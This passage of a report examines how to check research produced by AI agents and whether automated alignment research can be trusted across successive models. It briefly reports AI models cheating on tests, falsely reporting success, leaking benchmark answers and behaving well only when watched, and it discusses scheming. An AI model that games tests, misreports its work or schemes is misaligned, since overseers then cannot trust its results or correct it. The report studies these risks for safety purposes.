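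False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If five of the errors on A's list are not real errors, and B did not report them, the total should be 15 × 15 / 12, or about 19. Someone has to confirm the findings before counting them.

The evaluator can make a similar estimate with one checker by planting errors in the report. If the checker finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 real ones, its detection rate is about 80% and the report probably contains around 50 real errors. This estimate is also too low if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones.

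### Checkers that read and checkers that run code

Detection also depends on what a checker can do. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the experiments used language models with at most 14 billion weights, so agents could check the results by running code.

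One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each submission. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, but the reviews did not reliably distinguish sound papers from flawed ones. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's AI editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half the drafts submitted were broken, such an objection would be justified only 52% of the time.

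When the referees were offline, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. In the first, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The second submission gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

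Three submissions are too few to estimate a detection rate. Better evidence comes from a guest editor who turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' labels were therefore somewhat informative, but an evaluator who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a main conclusion. A text-only review can identify possible problems with little effort, as long as someone then tests them.

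Running code helped much less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. These errors occur when a program sends too many requests to a service.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents produced more rigorous research than humans, but the comparison is weak evidence about rigour. According to Maier, it relied on two Gemini models that read the papers' text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple test with scrambled text.

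### People working with AI checkers

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI check research better together, using a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings.

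The human-only teams could not use AI, and the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
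| Teams that proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as the human-only teams, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. They found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps ChatGPT drew their attention to small problems, although the trial wasn't designed to show why the teams' results differed.

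The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, before the reasoning models that found 30% of errors in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test, so its AI-led results are badly out of date. It is less clear whether people helped by a current model would still find fewer major errors. In the small DiscoveryAgent study, reviewers with an AI auditor and full records found many more planted errors than reviewers without them. The trial still shows that adding AI to a human team can make it worse at finding major errors, the most important part of the job. An evaluator who plans to use such a team should test the whole team on planted errors, not only the AI.

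Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that the teams using ChatGPT raised more false alarms. But many of the AI-led teams reported no errors at all, which would keep their false alarms low.

### False accusations and the author's reply

A false accusation can lead a journal to reject a sound paper, or a company to abandon a safety method that works. AI checkers can now make very large numbers of accusations. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on 4,452 sets of code and data from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. If only 2% of those articles were flagged in error, there would be about 70 false accusations.

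Some checkers are quite precise. For example, human experts confirmed nearly all the fabrications that FabScore reported. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system called AuditOwl to examine 100 conference papers. AuditOwl tried to refute its findings before reporting them, and reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged two incorrect and ten trivial. With a sample this small, the true share of incorrect findings could be as high as about 5%. The audited papers' authors might also have explanations that an outside reviewer wouldn't think of.

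Checkers sometimes make very simple mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers of the ICML 2026 reproductions withdrew a claim that one paper's result was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. To measure how often a checker raises false alarms like this, the evaluator has to give it sound reports as well as reports with planted errors.

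*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) shows how easily a checker's errors can be blamed on the system being tested. The researchers built a benchmark for coding agents and found 28 defects in their own checking programs, 24 of which caused the programs to reject correct work. They had at first blamed the AI model in all but one of the 28 cases. They then solved every task exactly as instructed to see whether the checker would accept the result, and found that four of the required accuracy levels were impossible to reach that way.

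The person who did the work can often clear up a misunderstanding faster than anyone else. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, while its code prints their squares, 0.64 and 0.36. The author explains that the script printed the mean squared error under a heading for its square root, and corrects the script. The checker reruns it and gets 0.80 and 0.60.

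They made this exchange part of an audit of 36 papers for the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each table and figure, authors stated which command produced it, how long the command took, and which parts others could not reproduce. One AI agent ran the code, and another decided whether any problem needed a response from the authors. Human reviewers had to approve each request before it went to the authors.

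The agents failed to get a result from the code for 85 of 133 tables and figures. For 68 of those, they saw no need to contact the authors, who might already have explained, for example, that the data were private. For three of the 48 successes, they found something for the authors to clarify or fix. Human reviewers approved 20 requests in total, and closed all of them after the authors had replied and the agents or reviewers had made further checks. Some results had still not been reproduced, so a closed request means only that the authors had dealt with the specific concern.

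Dong and colleagues also repeated the audit for the ten papers that had received requests for a response, with and without the authors' statements. The agent requested a response in 68 of 117 assessments with the statements and 84 of 117 without them. Some of the 16 additional requests were probably false accusations, but a statement can also lead the agent to excuse a real fault. The researchers cite a test of another AI system in which rewriting the authors' explanations improved the evaluations of unchanged papers.

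An evaluator should treat a reply to an accusation as a new claim to check, especially if it comes from a research agent that can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. A useful reply points to a file or log entry that existed before the accusation, or to a short calculation that someone else can run.

### Does another model family provide independent evidence?

If the same model writes a report and checks it, it may make the same mistake twice. A common precaution is to use a checker from a different model family, usually one made by a different company. ARIS recommends this, and Torres reports that MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents, draws its reviewers from different families where possible.

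The benefit of adding a second checker depends on how often both miss the same errors. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both. But if half of each checker's misses are errors that neither can detect, and the rest are independent, about 5.3% will get past both, so the second checker roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them by a factor of ten.

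None of the studies described here measures this overlap between families, and their indirect evidence is mixed. The natural bug that Claude Sonnet missed in VeriLoop's test was in a project written by Claude Haiku. Codex, from another family, found the bug every time, but so did Haiku. For this bug, at least, sharing a family with the author did not determine whether a checker succeeded.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an OpenAI model carry out five studies and Claude Opus 5.5 rerun them from their records. Claude found problems of interpretation, which the OpenAI model then fixed. Fujimura did not try a reviewer from the same model family, so the gain may have come from rerunning the work or from a fresh look at it, rather than from using a different model family.

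Models from different companies can share assumptions because they learn from many of the same texts, and checkers can also pick up an assumption from the report they are checking. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using Codex to look for flaws in AI-assisted economic theory, warns that a false intermediate step would go undetected if both models accepted it. The same is true of a simulation that supports the claim only with the one seed it used, where running more seeds would help more than asking another model to read the same output.

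The evaluator can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same 20 planted errors. Suppose each misses four. If the misses were unrelated, the checkers would share about one on average, and three or more only about 1% of the time. Three shared misses would strongly suggest that the checkers have a common blind spot or that some errors are hard for any checker. Either way, the pair would miss three of the 20, only one fewer than a single checker.

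A second checker also adds its own false alarms. In VeriLoop's test, Codex alone made no mistakes, so rejecting a project whenever either Codex or the program flagged a problem only added the program's two false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest giving the program's warnings about numbers to the AI auditor as evidence and letting it decide whether they matter.

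## Relying on alignment research done by AI systems

If the changed training in the truthfulness experiment proved useless, a company that had adopted it would lose some computing time and could go back to the usual training. The stakes are higher when a company uses such research to decide whether a new, more capable model is safe to deploy.

### Using each model to make the next one safe

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and AI companies hope to automate much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also do safety and alignment research. For now, people at the company set the research priorities and decide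 whether to deploy a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes AI systems doing a growing share of AI development. Anthropic ran its April weak-to-strong study partly to find out whether models could help align themselves.

The main argument for automating alignment research is speed. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that if AI systems speed up capabilities work while safety work depends on slow, scarce humans, those humans will probably run out of time unless companies slow down considerably.

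Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a simplified version of the plan to automate alignment research. Researchers first build a model, Agent 0, and confirm that it isn't scheming (secretly pursuing an objective of its own). People and many copies of Agent 0 then do the research needed to align a more capable model, Agent 1. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps with the same research for Agent 2, and people do a smaller share of the work each time.

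An unnoticed error is especially harmful here. If the company wrongly judges Agent 1 safe, it deploys a dangerous model, which then helps produce the evidence about Agent 2. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could be wrong for decades without serious consequences, but a company that wrongly believes a powerful model is safe may discover the mistake only when the model does serious harm.

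Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. An agent deliberately sabotaging the research would be a further danger, but they set it aside.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks crisp and the rest fuzzy. People can judge many fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

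Alignment research produces many results that are hard to check because nobody can safely measure the most important outcomes. For example, a company can't give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm to see whether it would. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and probes that read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what a good result on the substitute implies for the powerful model.

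Human researchers also get these judgements wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents to be harder to spot, mainly because developers train agents partly on human approval. Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. If training removes 80 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 20 remain, and reviewers will notice only half of them. The reports have improved, but a clean review is now weaker evidence that a report is sound.

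Agents can make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry, and the agents' arguments may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues support these predictions mostly by reasoning, and the failures they cite in existing models are cruder than the ones they predict. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It is an open question whether further training will mainly make errors rarer or make them subtler.

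The usual records of human review would not answer that question. Ding and colleagues point out that if a record contains only "accept" or "reject", a carefully reviewed result that was approved looks the same as a rubber-stamped one. A company could learn more by giving its reviewers some reports with planted errors, as it would when testing an AI checker.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

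An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if the uncertainty reported in each study behind it is correct. Suppose Agent 0 produces ten studies suggesting that Agent 1 is safe, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten studies also rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of what drives the behaviour of AI agents, and that there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false. If it is false, all ten studies fail together. The chance of this is

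0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or one in 20. More studies of the same kind cannot bring it below 5%.

| Evidence | Chance that every study is wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten studies with nothing in common | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 5% |
| Twenty studies that share the assumption | 5% |
| Ten that share the assumption and one that doesn't | 0.5% |
| Ten that share the assumption, after a test cuts the doubt about it to 1% | 1% |

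One study that avoids the assumption reduces the risk tenfold, while ten more that share it make almost no difference.

An assessor could know how reliable each study is and still miss the problem. Each study now has a 14.5% chance of being wrong (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), only slightly worse than before. An assessor who knew that figure exactly but treated the studies as independent would put the chance of all ten being wrong at about four in a billion.

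The 5% is the chance that the evidence is worthless, which is different from the chance that Agent 1 is scheming. If the assumption is false, the evaluator is left with their estimate from before the ten studies. If that estimate was a 20% chance of scheming, the shared assumption would add about one percentage point to the risk (0.05 × 0.2), or more if the assumption is especially likely to fail for models that scheme.

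Studies can share an assumption because the same agent wrote them, because they use the same method, or because their human reviewers have the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Like a claim graph, the network can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. The evaluator could instead ask an agent to pick a few key studies. These would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

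### What Anthropic's agents achieved

Some alignment problems are much easier to measure than scheming. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten such problems, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations. The paper is the current version of the Anthropic study in which agents had to freeze a mini-paper before training.

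For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark by the share of the safety gap that a method closed. They used the formula that the April study used for performance gap recovered, with the original model's score as the starting point and a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. The mean counted as zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one.

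Anthropic's announcement reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed an average of 85% across several runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

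Other tests avoid some of that bias. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the failure in conversation. The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests the variety of benchmarks mattered.

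In an experiment closer to the plan for successive models, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit used to measure the 65%.

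These results are good evidence that agents can already do useful alignment research on failures that people know how to measure. Cheating does not explain the results, since only one of the 39 methods flagged for cheating reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitoring might catch less cheating in future.

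### What the study's own record reveals

A safety method is less useful if it makes a model less capable. Chen and colleagues therefore tested models on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's.

This check can miss large drops in performance. The instruction-following test has 200 prompts, so a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Its 95% interval extends about 6.4 points in each direction, and two such intervals overlap until the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that a method fails the check only if its score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, depending on the test.

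Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but if the methods had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The cases are not fully independent, because they share prompts and some start from the same model, but a real loss is still by far the most likely explanation. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would have been a more sensitive test.

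The other abilities held up better. General knowledge scores stayed the same or rose in eight cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven, although the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

Anthropic's announcement says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The paper's appendix is more careful, saying that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". An earlier version of the paper, by Chen and colleagues, had "Reliably" in its title and said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The more cautious current version drops both and limits its title to "well-characterized" failures.

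The held-out benchmarks also have a narrower scope than their name suggests. Chen and colleagues chose each one to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimised for. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so success on the first is not evidence about the second. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out questions come from one of the benchmarks the agents used, though they cover different games for power seeking and a different regulation for privacy.

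The ten successes share several components, so they are not ten independent confirmations. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 created the scenarios and judged the answers. If Sonnet 4.6 cannot recognise some subtle form of deception, all the audits could miss it.

### Judging the work or the system that did it

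Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, a reader could check its equations or find out how competent and careful its authors are. Re-scoring a model evaluates the output, while measuring how many planted errors a checker finds evaluates the process, because the result helps the evaluator decide how far to trust that checker's other verdicts.

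People often have good evidence about how their human colleagues produce research. They may know that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, which is harder to establish for an AI agent. Researchers can try to predict how an agent will behave on tasks they can't check by studying its behavior on tasks they can check, or by examining its internal workings. They have to rely more on this prediction when the work itself is harder to evaluate.

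Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that experiments can test, since humans have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. They have a worse record with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where they can only think and argue about the answer. Carlsmith suggests automating the testable research first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Companies have a commercial reason to develop such methods, because they need good evaluation to automate other kinds of work.

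Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about much of this. Carlsmith accepts that turning many experiments into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems that do alignment research at an expert level won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think combining the experiments is one of the tasks people are likely to get wrong, so good experiments would not be enough.

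*Automation collapse*, an online post about automated safety research, asks how much of the work people need to understand. It describes four levels.

| Level | Who designs the safety method | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | Their own design |
| 2 | AI | Test results |
| 3 | AI | Test results and the reasoning behind the method |
| 4 | AI | Nothing, because they trust the AI to know when it is right |

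At level 2, passing a test is evidence of safety only if an unsafe method would probably fail it. Someone has to give reasons to believe this, and those reasons must cover the agent, its working environment and the tests together. The whole arrangement therefore needs as much scrutiny as a safety method designed by people. In this sense level 2 is equivalent to level 1, even though it seems to let people skip understanding the method. The Anthropic study was mostly at level 2, because benchmark scores determined which methods won, though a person could use the mini-papers for level 3 checks.

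The post doesn't treat the collapse as a reason to avoid automation, which might still make progress much faster. One commenter adds that the necessary argument could be simple, and that level 3 also needs an argument made in advance, because someone has to explain why people would reject a bad justification written by an AI.

Level 3 checks can be difficult even when the evidence is genuine. Suppose an agent keeps rewording a harmless request until a model misbehaves. If the final wording would almost never occur in practice, the misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model is misaligned. A reviewer has to know how the agent found the prompt to recognise this.

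### Applying the checks to a safety assessment

Suppose a company wants to use the truthfulness result in the overall safety assessment of its next model. Several checks can help, but they leave different kinds of uncertainty.

| Question | Useful check | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the 12 runs happen as described? | Compare the log with the scheduler's record, and replay sampled steps | Work done on other computers |
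| Do the saved models reach their reported scores? | Re-score them | Very little |
| Did the method cause the gain? | Train with new seeds and a well-tuned baseline | Small effects |
| Does the method work on larger models? | Train one larger pair | Whether the gain survives later training |
| Does a higher score mean the model is more honest? | Use tests built in different ways | Whether the tests cover the kinds of dishonesty that matter |
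| Would the model stay honest if lying gave it a large advantage? | Simulate such situations | Whether it would behave the same way in a real one |
| How much does the result add to the other evidence? | List shared data, models, graders and assumptions | Assumptions that nobody listed |

Putting more resources into the first four questions generally gives firmer answers, but the last three depend much more on judgement. For example, a simulation may be unrealistic, or the model may recognise that it is in one. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show that a simulation predicts real behaviour.

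The evaluator can still reduce how much they have to judge by checking assumptions that many studies share. The whole assessment depends on these assumptions, so they are often worth checking before commissioning another study. Suppose the assessment uses five studies that all use the same AI model to grade answers. Marking a sample of the saved answers by hand would test whether the grader is accurate, which matters to all five studies, without training any models. If the grader often mistakes confident answers for honest ones, five apparently separate successes may have the same fault.

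### Conditions for handing over more of the work

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and notes that one can happen without the other. For example, executives who approve every deployment but rely entirely on an AI system's safety assessment have handed over trust but not decisions.

Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which people hand over the main responsibility for alignment research once agents outperform them at every relevant task. That condition is hard to test for tasks on which people can't reliably recognise a good answer. Bowkis and colleagues want agents to perform those tasks reliably from the start, and they discuss two ways to train them. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but they can't yet predict when it will. They could also use a form of scalable oversight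 that divides a hard judgement into parts people can check, but they still lack a good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* accepts a less certain standard because it considers a situation with little time. The agents must not be scheming, and must be aligned and competent on work that people can't easily check. A reasonable target for their judgement and research ability is the level of top human experts. Redwood recommends deferring to agents that are only slightly more capable than necessary, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme. It would test the agents' behaviour after ruling out reasons the tests might be misleading, such as a model behaving well only when it notices a test.

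Redwood hopes that agents that are good enough at the start will improve their own alignment and that of their successors. It guesses that agents with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over other dangers. But it admits that nobody really knows how good the start has to be, and it would much prefer more time. Undetected errors are a concern here too, because agents can correct their successors' flaws only if they can recognise them.

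*Automation collapse* recommends that a company write down, before automated research begins, why its tests would catch an unsafe model, and then ask whether a simpler arrangement with less automation would work as well. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at the level of top experts, and people could still supervise such a system.

Some of these conditions can be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that evaluators have answers that weren't in that data. They also propose that one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. Good results would justify more trust in the agents on similar tasks, but evaluators would still be unsure how well the agents do when nobody knows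 the answer.

A company can also hand over the work one task at a time, as Redwood discusses. Chen and colleagues, for example, recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. People could also keep deciding what the results imply for the next model until agents have a track record on that kind of judgement.

Each handover also affects the next one. If Agent 1 will do research on Agent 2, Bowkis and colleagues want Agent 1's safety assessment to include the probability that people will be able to evaluate that research well enough. Small risks add up over a series of models. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten handovers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.
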